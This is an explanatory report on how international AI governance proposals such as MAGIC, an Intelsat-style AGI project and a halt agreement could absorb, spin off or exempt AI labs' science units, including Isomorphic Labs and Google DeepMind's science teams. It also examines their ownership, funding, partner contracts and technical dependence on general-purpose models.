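# What would happen to AI labs' science divisions under an international AI project

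## What would an international AI project take over?

An international AI project would be a joint effort by several governments to build advanced general-purpose AI under their own oversight, usually with a ban on rival efforts. No such project exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted several proposals, some of which include voting shares and treaty text. The main aims of these proposals are to end the race between companies and countries, so that the developers of the most powerful systems have time to make them safe, and to keep any one country from controlling the resulting AI.

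The companies that an international AI project would hire or displace do scientific research as well as build chatbots. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, employs scientists who work on proteins and weather, and the drug company Isomorphic Labs grew out of it. A science unit is a team, subsidiary or former team whose main work is scientific research or its commercial use. If governments founded an international project, the science units would have to join it, become independent, or stay where they are. The outcome depends heavily on the project's design, because most of the drafts propose taking over the largest training runs but say little about taking over companies.

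Governments have so far agreed only to much looser arrangements. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release and for states to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). At the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems surpass people, with safeguards in place before each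 step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). None of these would create a joint developer or move a science unit, so the evidence on a takeover comes from drafts.

### Models, weights and training compute

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in today's systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or modify it. Because weights are stored in a file that can be copied, a lab could hand its model to an international project and still have it, so any rule about transferring a model also needs to cover the copy left behind.

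Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. Many proposals use training compute as a legal threshold. Regulators would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but they often learn of them only after training, whereas developers can estimate compute beforehand. Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide, since they require thousands of expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers.

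The bans in the drafts target general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, rather than domain-specific models, which work in only one field. Google DeepMind's Gemini is a general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and interprets images. AlphaFold, from the same laboratory, is a domain-specific model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

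Intergovernmental bodies can already work on the second kind without a monopoly. CERN, the European particle physics organisation, and Mistral, a French AI company that remains private, have signed a statement of intent to build a model from billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, 2026).

### One permitted developer: MAGIC

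The most centralised design, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023), proposed one highly secure facility as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Signatory states would make cloud-computing providers refuse any training run above a set size, and would add controls on the supply of advanced chips. All states could join and share in the benefits, though far fewer would take part in the most sensitive research. The proposal does not include a voting rule.

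An existing lab would lose the right to train its next large model once the moratorium began. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the facility to attract the best researchers through its funding, reputation and exclusive resources. They would bind those researchers with secrecy agreements and clauses against joining similar AI projects afterwards. They do not describe buying or seizing labs, so staff would move individually and the company they left would keep what it owned.

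Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue outside the project. But the MAGIC proposal also has the facility begin with narrow scientific work, and its first expected output is scientific breakthroughs, "such as an extension of the capabilities achieved by Alphafold." A protein-modelling team outside MAGIC could therefore be legal and still have to compete for staff with a government-funded rival in its field.

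### Governments own, companies build: Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation, describes a more commercial arrangement in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. COMSAT, a private American company, managed Intelsat's system and hired other companies through competitive contracts to develop the technology. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

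The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Only countries would vote, and their votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies.

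Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Forethought doesn't specify whether two-thirds of the votes means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes. If it means all equity, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, almost everything the other founders hold. If it means only voting equity, and companies have bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 voting points, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The founders' consent would then be the only check, and the draft treaty text at the end of the note omits that condition.

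These rules directly affect labs, because the major decisions include which lab to hire and whether to pass intellectual property to a private company. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would own the resulting models.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends a monopoly only over large training runs that aim at catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens, or at AI R&D automation (using AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI). Labs without a contract could therefore stay open, keep doing other advanced work and profit from it. According to the note, outsiders might be able to modify a permitted model into a forbidden one, and this problem could be too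 hard to solve.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of the work is closer to work in progress and that the organisation does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. A lab that signed on as a contractor could not count on keeping its first terms, because the arrangement is designed to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The permanent terms might be very different, as in the satellite precedent, where the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT after a transition period.

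### Nobody builds: a halt agreement

Scher and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject a joint project. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safe, and that an international body would know no better than a company. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would therefore stop everyone from developing it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council, which other powerful states could later join. The coalition would prohibit training above a compute limit, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and monitor the world's AI chips. People could keep using existing AI.

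Under this agreement, a lab would have no international project to join. It could keep selling its current models as they aged, but its scientists would have no international employer to move to. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, now advocates prohibition and, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urges governments to act before another warning shot.

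### The alternative that leaves AI in companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would mostly keep governments out of ownership. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shares sold to people and governments around the world. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to expropriate them. Bostrom argues that this is more feasible than a treaty organisation because property and corporate law already exist and work, while a treaty organisation would take years to set up, struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries, and face resistance from the companies whose cooperation it needs. In mid-2025 he thought it very unlikely that the United States, China and others would all shut down their own efforts for a single joint one. The two leading AI powers were absent even from the September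 2026 statement, a far more modest request, so there is little reason to revise that judgement.

Science units would mostly stay with their current owners under this model. The exception is a variant with a single favoured company, which might buy its competitors and merge them into its own efforts. A competitor's science unit could then get a new owner through an ordinary corporate purchase, with no international project involved.

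### Hired, displaced or absorbed

If an Intelsat-style project hired Google DeepMind, the laboratory would remain part of Alphabet and keep its science teams without a rule requiring it. But the project would own the new general-purpose models, so a DeepMind biology team might need a licence to use a model its own colleagues had trained.

Neither MAGIC nor the halt agreement would confiscate a lab's science unit, but a lab that lost its right to train large models might no longer have the money to run it. Alphabet would suffer only a setback, because it earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their main business, selling access to general-purpose models, and their science units might become either their most valuable remaining asset or the first expense they cut.

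The fate of a lab's science units would need an explicit decision if the project absorbed the whole lab, and Belfield gives the clearest account of how that might happen. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The American government would probably make the decisions, and the others would have at most a right to information and consultation. The partnership would start with a pilot training run and grow if that went well. In a later phase, private developers "could be fully integrated into the project." Labs that stayed outside would not be banned, but chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Those labs could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's.

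Belfield describes this step in terms of the largest training runs and does not discuss an integrated company's other businesses. On a narrow reading, the partnership takes over only the people and machines that train the largest models, and the rest of the company continues to operate. On a wide reading, it takes over the whole company, including assets such as a protein database, a weather model or shares in a drug developer, unless the agreement excludes them. The shares would be included by default, even though the designers of a project to control superintelligence probably wouldn't want a drug developer.

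### Absorption, spin-off and exemption

A science unit therefore has three possible outcomes. Under *absorption*, its staff, models and other assets move into the international project. Under a *spin-off*, it separates from its parent and continues as an independent company or non-profit. Under an *exemption*, it stays with its owner and keeps working, either because the rules do not cover it, as would be the case for the science teams of a hired lab, or because somebody has negotiated a clause that expressly permits it.

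The outcomes apply to assets as well as to organisations. A unit's assets include people, model weights, data, chips, patents and contracts with customers, and the project could take some of these without the others. Governments might want a unit's chips and its best machine-learning engineers but have no use for its laboratory contracts, and the engineers could decline to join.

Suppose a unit has built a protein model, runs a drug business based on it, and shares a computing cluster with its parent's general-purpose work. The project might absorb the cluster and the engineers who know how to run very large training jobs. Outside investors might buy the drug business, with a licence to the protein model, and turn it into a separate company. The parent might keep the model and the remaining biologists under an exemption, but then have to rent computing time elsewhere.

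## Which science units are at stake, and who owns them?

The science units that a project could absorb, spin off or exempt differ greatly in legal form. Isomorphic Labs is a company with its own shareholders, including investment funds linked to three governments. Google DeepMind's science groups are teams of employees, with no shares to buy. The protein researchers who became known for their work at Meta left in 2023 and now work for a non-profit, so no AI lab owns their unit any more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also do scientific work through internal groups and programmes.

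### Isomorphic Labs: a drug company inside Alphabet

Alphabet spun Isomorphic Labs out of DeepMind in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025). The aim was to turn the research behind AlphaFold into medicines. Alphabet still counts Isomorphic among its own businesses, so it is not a spin-off in the sense defined above. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind are separate units under Alphabet, and a project could take over one without the other.

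Isomorphic Labs Limited is a private limited company registered in Britain and incorporated on 24 February 2021, according to Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, is its founder and chief executive. He was running both organisations in January 2024, when Endpoints News covered Isomorphic's first drug partnerships. A project that hired Google DeepMind's leadership could therefore deprive Isomorphic of its chief executive without taking over the company. Companies House's *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* does not list Hassabis as a director. One of the directors it lists gives an address in Barrow Street, Dublin, where Google has its European headquarters.

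Isomorphic's main product is IsoDDE, a drug design engine made up of a collection of AI models. The protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts can show where a drug might attach. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a candidate molecule would bind there, so chemists can decide which candidates to make and test. Isomorphic keeps the engine to itself and uses it for its own drugs and its partners' drugs.

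In its announcement of a partnership with Johnson & Johnson, Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, as a model it developed with Google DeepMind, its former parent. If a project absorbed Google DeepMind and exempted Isomorphic, somebody would have to decide what rights each side kept in that model.

Isomorphic has grown quickly. It had about 90 staff in January 2024 according to Endpoints News, more than 200 in spring 2025 according to NBC Philadelphia, and more than 350 by May 2026 according to *Isomorphic Labs' $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*. They work in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so a transfer would involve employees in three countries. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reports that research spending rose from £12 million in 2022 to £49 million in 2023,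 a year in which the company had no turnover. It had not yet raised any outside funding.

### Who has invested in Isomorphic

Isomorphic took no outside money for its first four years. It has since announced three funding rounds, which total $7.7 billion according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

| Round | Amount | Led by | Other new investors |
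|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | GV |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz and several others |

Part of the $7.7 billion came from Alphabet, which invested in every round. Two other investors, GV and CapitalG, are Alphabet investment funds. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes Alphabet's latest contribution as significant but gives no amount.

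The May round brought in governments through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, Temasek, which the Singaporean state owns, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. All three invested again in November. None has published the size of its stake, which may be small. But a project that absorbed Isomorphic would take property from states as well as private investors. Under Forethought's Intelsat plan, Britain would have a founder's say in that decision, but Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would not.

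Besides money, Britain has offered Isomorphic access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas (Sovereign AI, 2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, described the investment as a way of "making sure those breakthroughs are developed here". After saying this in public, the British government would probably resist moving the company's scientists to a secure facility abroad.

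Isomorphic Labs has not disclosed its valuation. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that the latest round would value the company at about $50 billion. At that valuation, investors would have bought 10% of the company for their $5 billion if the figure includes the new money, or about 9% if it doesn't. Outside investors' share would be smaller, since Alphabet was one of the buyers.

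### How much of Isomorphic Alphabet still owns

Alphabet's filings do not give its percentage stake in Isomorphic. Item 1 of its annual report for 2025 lists Isomorphic under "Other Bets", the group's name for its businesses outside Google, along with the self-driving car company Waymo.

The closest thing to an ownership figure is an accounting item called noncontrolling interests. When a parent controls a subsidiary but doesn't own all of it, the parent includes the whole subsidiary in its accounts and reports the other shareholders' portion separately. Alphabet (2026) reports $7.1 billion of these interests at the end of June 2026, up from $3.4 billion six months earlier. Isomorphic's May round may explain part of the rise. But readers can't work out Alphabet's share of Isomorphic from the total, because it covers every subsidiary with outside shareholders and records book values, which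 can be far below what investors would pay. The total also predates the $5 billion round.

British company data does not establish who controls Isomorphic. Endole's latest confirmation statement for the company (a yearly filing that confirms a British company's registered details) is dated 23 February 2025, about five weeks before Isomorphic announced its first outside investment. *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, on the similar service CorpSignals, indicates that no shareholder has as much as 25%. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's treatment of Isomorphic as one of its businesses, and Alphabet is the better source. As of December 2026, Alphabet most likely still controls Isomorphic, with a stake that has shrunk by an unknown amount in each funding round.

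This arrangement may not last. Asked in May 2026 whether Isomorphic might separate fully from Alphabet, Hassabis said "That's definitely one of the options" (Quartz, 2026). Alphabet is already giving up control of another subsidiary, the internet provider GFiber. It agreed in March 2026 to transfer GFiber to a new company in return for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion note and 49.99% of the equity, and it expects to stop accounting for GFiber as a subsidiary once the deal closes. A similar deal for Isomorphic before any project began would make it an independent company with Alphabet as a large investor, so rules for AI developers and their subsidiaries might not cover it.

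Alphabet could also part with Isomorphic without losing much revenue. Its Other Bets segment, which includes Isomorphic, brought in $382 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 0.3% of the group's $119.8 billion. Alphabet's main loss would be the value of its Isomorphic shares.

### What Isomorphic owes its partners

Isomorphic designs drugs for four large pharmaceutical companies. In a typical agreement, the partner pays at the start and makes further payments if the work reaches agreed stages.

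The first two deals, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, date from January 2024. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments. Novartis paid $37.5 million for work on three targets (molecules in the body that a drug is meant to act on), with up to $1.2 billion to follow. Less than 3% of the combined maximum was certain when the deals were signed. Novartis added up to three more research programmes in February 2025, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*.

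Johnson & Johnson joined as a partner in January 2026. Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs on computers, and Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory experiments and develops the drugs further. The newest partner is MSD, known in the United States as Merck, which signed on 19 November 2026, two days after the $5 billion round. The agreement covers a single cancer target. Merck will supply data for the design engine and handle testing, manufacturing and sales. Isomorphic will receive an undisclosed upfront payment and could later earn milestone payments and royalties. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that Isomorphic may also choose to pay part of the development costs in exchange for higher royalties.

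These contracts would complicate a partial absorption. If a project took Isomorphic's engineers and model weights but not the company itself, Isomorphic would still owe its partners designs that it could no longer produce. If the project took the whole company, it would gain access to data that Merck had shared for only one purpose. The later stages of drug development would be disrupted less, because Johnson & Johnson and Merck carry out those stages under their deals.

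Isomorphic is also developing its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that more than 20 programmes were under way, Dina reports, but none had reached human trials. An earlier goal was to start trials by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Hassabis expected the first ones by the end of that year, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). In November he declined to give a new date, but said regulatory submissions were on track and the company would have more to announce in 2027.

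The delay makes Isomorphic harder to value. The company has reported positive preclinical results, from before any testing in people, but BioSpace noted that as of May 2026 it had not publicly identified a single drug molecule. An owner seeking compensation could cite a $50 billion valuation, while a government could reply that the company had never tested a drug in a patient.

### Google DeepMind's science teams

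The science groups inside Google DeepMind are teams, not companies, so they have no shareholders. Their scientists work for the same employer as the people who build Gemini. DeepMind began as an independent London company, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain research group in 2023.

Their projects cover at least five fields:

- **Genomics.** AlphaGenome, introduced in June 2025, reads a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how a mutation would affect the activity of genes.
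- **Weather.** The WeatherNext family of models produces global forecasts, which Google also uses in its own products. One of them, GenCast, generates many possible forecasts for the next 15 days so that users can see how likely each outcome is.
- **Fusion.** In 2022 the laboratory and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained an AI system to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside an experimental reactor. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that is building a larger machine.
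- **Enzymes.** Researchers at the University of Portsmouth have used AlphaFold's predictions, with the laboratory's help, in their search for enzymes that break down plastic.
- **Mathematics.** AlphaProof writes proofs that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, uses Gemini to write computer programs and improve them through repeated testing.

The teams are not companies, so Google can move or dissolve them with an ordinary management decision, as it did when it broke up the AlphaFold team. A project that absorbed all of Google DeepMind would acquire them automatically. Spinning them off would take more work, because Alphabet would first have to create a company and decide which employees, models, patents and computing contracts belonged in it, much as it did for Isomorphic in 2021.

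Outsiders cannot see what the science teams cost. Alphabet says some of its AI research is centralised, and that this research includes developing its frontier models and supports all of its businesses. That description fits Google DeepMind, but it does not separate spending on weather or genomics from spending on Gemini. A buyer or a government would have to work out a budget for the science teams before it could put a price on them.

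The teams have commitments to other institutions. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, an intergovernmental research centre near Cambridge, England, jointly provide a free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. The institute hosts the database, so the existing predictions would probably remain available whatever happened to Google DeepMind, but updates might not. The fusion partnership depends more on Google DeepMind's continued participation, because the partners are working together on a machine that is still under construction.

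### Meta's protein team, which Meta no longer owns

Meta once had one of the leading protein research groups, but that group no longer belongs among the units at stake. Alexander Rives started and led the Evolutionary Scale Modeling project at Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. The team trained language models on protein sequences, much as other groups train them on text. Its results included ESMFold, which predicts protein structures, and a database of more than 600 million predicted structures, according to Quartz.

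Goldman (2024) reported in *Meta axed his AI biology research team* that Meta disbanded its AI biology research team of about a dozen scientists in August 2023, during cost-cutting that led to more than 20,000 redundancies. The company wanted to focus on commercial AI products. Rives was not very surprised, and told Goldman that "Meta is not a biotechnology company".

Rives and a core group of former colleagues then founded EvolutionaryScale as a new company, not a division that Meta had separated and sold. In June 2024 it announced its first large funding round, more than $142 million from backers that included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the venture firm Lux Capital, Amazon, and Nvidia's investment arm. Meta was not among the named investors. EvolutionaryScale was a public-benefit company, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*. Such a company has shareholders and may make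 a profit, but its charter also commits it to a public purpose.

On the same day, EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user can specify some of these features, and the model proposes a protein that fits. The researchers used it to design a new fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. The company planned to give academics free access to open versions and to sell a commercial version to drug companies.

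EvolutionaryScale was an independent business only briefly. In November 2025 its team agreed to join Biohub, a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan. Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025) describes a transaction with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the couple's philanthropic organisation, that would move the team to Biohub. The law firm, which represented EvolutionaryScale, does not call the deal a purchase of the company and gives no price. Its lawyers on the deal included specialists in mergers, licensing and executive pay, which would be consistent with a deal to hire the staff and license the technology but does not prove that this is what happened.

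Rives became head of science at Biohub and kept academic positions at MIT and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts. Zuckerberg leads Meta and co-founded Biohub, but Meta does not own Biohub. Biohub is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so it has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits to private individuals.

A project that took over every frontier lab would therefore not acquire this team, even if it absorbed all of Meta. It could offer the scientists jobs or fund their research, but to control the unit it would need Biohub's agreement or a rule that covered medical charities as well as AI companies.

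### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI and Anthropic approach science mainly through their general-purpose models. In 2025, OpenAI started an internal group, OpenAI for Science, to help researchers use its models and to improve the models' scientific abilities. Anthropic began a programme in May 2025 that gives scientists free use of its Claude models, and in October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to laboratory software and scientific databases. Claude for Life Sciences is a version of Anthropic's main product, so it could not continue for long if Anthropic lost the right to offer Claude.

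Microsoft has a more distinct unit, AI for Science, which it formed within Microsoft Research in 2022. The group has built several domain-specific models. Aurora forecasts weather and air pollution, MatterGen proposes new materials, and BioEmu predicts the range of shapes a protein can take. These models resemble Google DeepMind's science projects more than they resemble Claude or GPT. The group's legal position is also similar to that of the Google DeepMind teams, because it is part of a large company whose revenue comes mostly from other products.

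### The units compared

The table covers the units as organisations. The staff figures come from different dates.

| Unit | Legal form and owner | Money | Staff | Main products | Obligations to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Private company; Alphabet appears to have control, with outside investors that include three state-linked funds | $7.7 billion raised in three rounds; reported value about $50 billion | More than 350 (May 2026) | IsoDDE; more than 20 drug programmes, none yet in human trials | Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and MSD; its investors |
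| Google DeepMind's science teams | Teams inside an Alphabet laboratory | Alphabet's research budget; no separate figure | No separate figure | AlphaGenome, WeatherNext, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve | European Bioinformatics Institute; Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| Meta's former protein team | Part of Biohub, a non-profit without shareholders | More than $142 million raised as EvolutionaryScale; now philanthropic funding | About a dozen at Meta (2023) | ESMFold, ESM3 | Biohub's charitable purpose |
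| OpenAI for Science | Group set up inside OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI's own funds | No separate figure | Scientific uses of GPT models | OpenAI's customers and research partners |
| Anthropic's science programmes | Programmes inside Anthropic | Anthropic's own funds | No separate figure | Claude for Life Sciences | Anthropic's customers and supported researchers |
| Microsoft's AI for Science | Group inside Microsoft Research | Microsoft's research budget | No separate figure | Aurora, MatterGen, BioEmu | Microsoft's research partners |

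## Can the science work be separated from the general-purpose model?

Ownership determines who could sell or transfer a science unit, but not whether the unit would still work afterwards. Isomorphic could be sold through an ordinary share sale and still be of little use to its new owner if its software needed a model that only the international project could run. A protein team inside Google DeepMind might be able to continue its work at almost any university if its model runs on a single computer.

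Anyone planning a separation would need to check six things for each unit:

- **Weights.** Does the unit have its own trained models? If so, did their training begin from the weights of a general-purpose model?
- **Code.** Can the unit take the software that trains and runs its models, or does that software work only inside the parent's systems?
- **Computing power.** How many chips does the unit need to run its current models and train the next ones, and who owns those chips?
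- **Data.** Do the training data come from public archives, from the parent, or from partners who supplied them under contract?
- **Staff.** Do the people who know how to improve the models still work there?
- **Access to a general-purpose model.** Which work would stop if the unit lost Gemini, GPT or Claude?

Access to a general-purpose model would usually be harder for a science unit to replace than computing power or staff. A unit with enough money can rent chips and hire engineers, but it can't buy a model that the project owns and refuses to license.

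### Models that work without Gemini

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. Neither its training nor its predictions involve Gemini or any other model of human language. Its developers trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures that laboratories have measured over several decades. A researcher enters the sequence of building blocks in each protein and a chemical description of any drug. The software then searches public databases for related proteins in other species, because building blocks that change together during evolution often touch each other in the folded protein. One neural network uses these patterns to estimate which parts lie close together. Another starts with a random cloud of atoms and shifts them, in many small steps, into a likely structure.

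A departing team could take AlphaFold 3 with it on a disk. The model runs on one data-centre chip and uses several hundred gigabytes of public sequence data. In 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for running it and made the weights available for academic research, and independent groups have since built their own versions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. One of these is Boltz, from researchers at MIT, who also published its training code. The main obstacle to separation would be AlphaFold 3's licence, which rules out commercial use. A spin-off that wanted to sell the model's predictions would need Google's permission or would have to switch to a version such as Boltz.

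AlphaGenome, the DNA model, would be about as easy to move. Google DeepMind trained it on public measurements of gene activity in human and mouse cells. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the model's predictions for the original and altered DNA. The lab said in June 2025 that one training run took four hours, so a small company could probably afford to repeat it on rented chips.

ESM3, the protein model from Meta's former team, is technically a language model, but it can't hold a conversation or write software. During training, the researchers hid parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function, and the model learned to fill in the gaps. Training it took much more compute than training AlphaGenome. According to EvolutionaryScale's paper, ESM3 has 98 billion weights and took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The team trained it as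 an independent company after leaving Meta, which is good evidence that a science unit can build a large domain-specific model without belonging to an AI lab.

Google DeepMind's weather and fusion-control models also work without Gemini. So does AlphaQubit, which the company describes as a system for identifying errors inside quantum computers. Each depends on measurements from somebody else's equipment, such as weather stations or an experimental reactor, so a new owner would need to keep those suppliers.

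### How AlphaEvolve uses Gemini

AlphaEvolve has no comparable model of its own. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop in which Gemini writes computer programs and ordinary software tests them:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
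3. Gemini reads the prompt and proposes changes to one of the programs.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. Easy tests come first, so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database favours the best programs but also keeps some weaker ones, because they may contain ideas that later prove useful. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with Gemini supplying the mutations. In 2025 the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49.

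The evaluator protects AlphaEvolve from Gemini's mistakes by giving a wrong program a bad score, however plausible it looks. But it also limits AlphaEvolve to tasks whose results a computer can check, so Novikov and colleagues exclude any that need experiments by hand and concentrate on mathematics, computer science and engineering. Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science team, similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that AI has the most impact in fields where evaluation is objective, fast and easy to repeat at scale.

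A spin-off could easily copy AlphaEvolve's code, but it would need another model to replace Gemini, which writes the programs. Although any language model would work in principle, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved as the underlying model did. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of the same type, used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve depends more on its model, which made it a much better tool. It can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and it needs thousands of proposals from the model instead of millions.

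Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would reduce the loss. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that works much like AlphaEvolve. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and some of its good results came from open-weight models. But AlphaEvolve achieved those published results using Gemini 2.0, which is now an old model. A spin-off might roughly match AlphaEvolve's 2025 performance but fall further behind an international project that held the latest Gemini.

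Computing power would be another constraint. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. Testing several thousand candidates this way would take hundreds of thousands of compute-hours, plus the computing power needed to run Gemini. For many mathematical problems, each candidate takes only seconds to test, so a team with a modest budget could still work on those.

### The AI co-scientist

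Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, produces research hypotheses and plans for testing them. It depends on Gemini even more heavily. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis and colleagues describe the system as a group of agents, each of which is Gemini with different instructions.

A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain leukaemia. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, and each gains or loses rating points as a chess player would. Other agents combine and rewrite the leading ideas, and collect common criticisms for the next round. The scientist then chooses which hypotheses to test. In the leukaemia case, some of the suggested drugs inhibited cancer cells in laboratory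 tests.

AlphaEvolve's scores come from running a program, but the co-scientist's rankings come mostly from Gemini's judgement. If a unit lost access to Gemini, it would still have AlphaEvolve's evaluators and database of tested programs. From the co-scientist, it would keep only the agents' instructions and a list of old hypotheses. It could give those instructions to another model, but would have to test again whether the rankings were any good.

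### AlphaEvolve speeds up Google's own AI work

Google also uses AlphaEvolve to make its AI development cheaper and faster, so the system is an example of AI R&D automation as well as a science tool.

Google's published gains cover several parts of its computing:

| Where Google used AlphaEvolve | Result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
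| A kernel used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Cache policies, which decide what data to keep within quick reach | Two days' work in place of months |

A kernel is a small program that performs a calculation a chip repeats constantly. The data-centre figure comes from Google Cloud, the kernel figures from Google DeepMind (2025), and the cache result from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). By May 2026 the company was also using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of AI chips.

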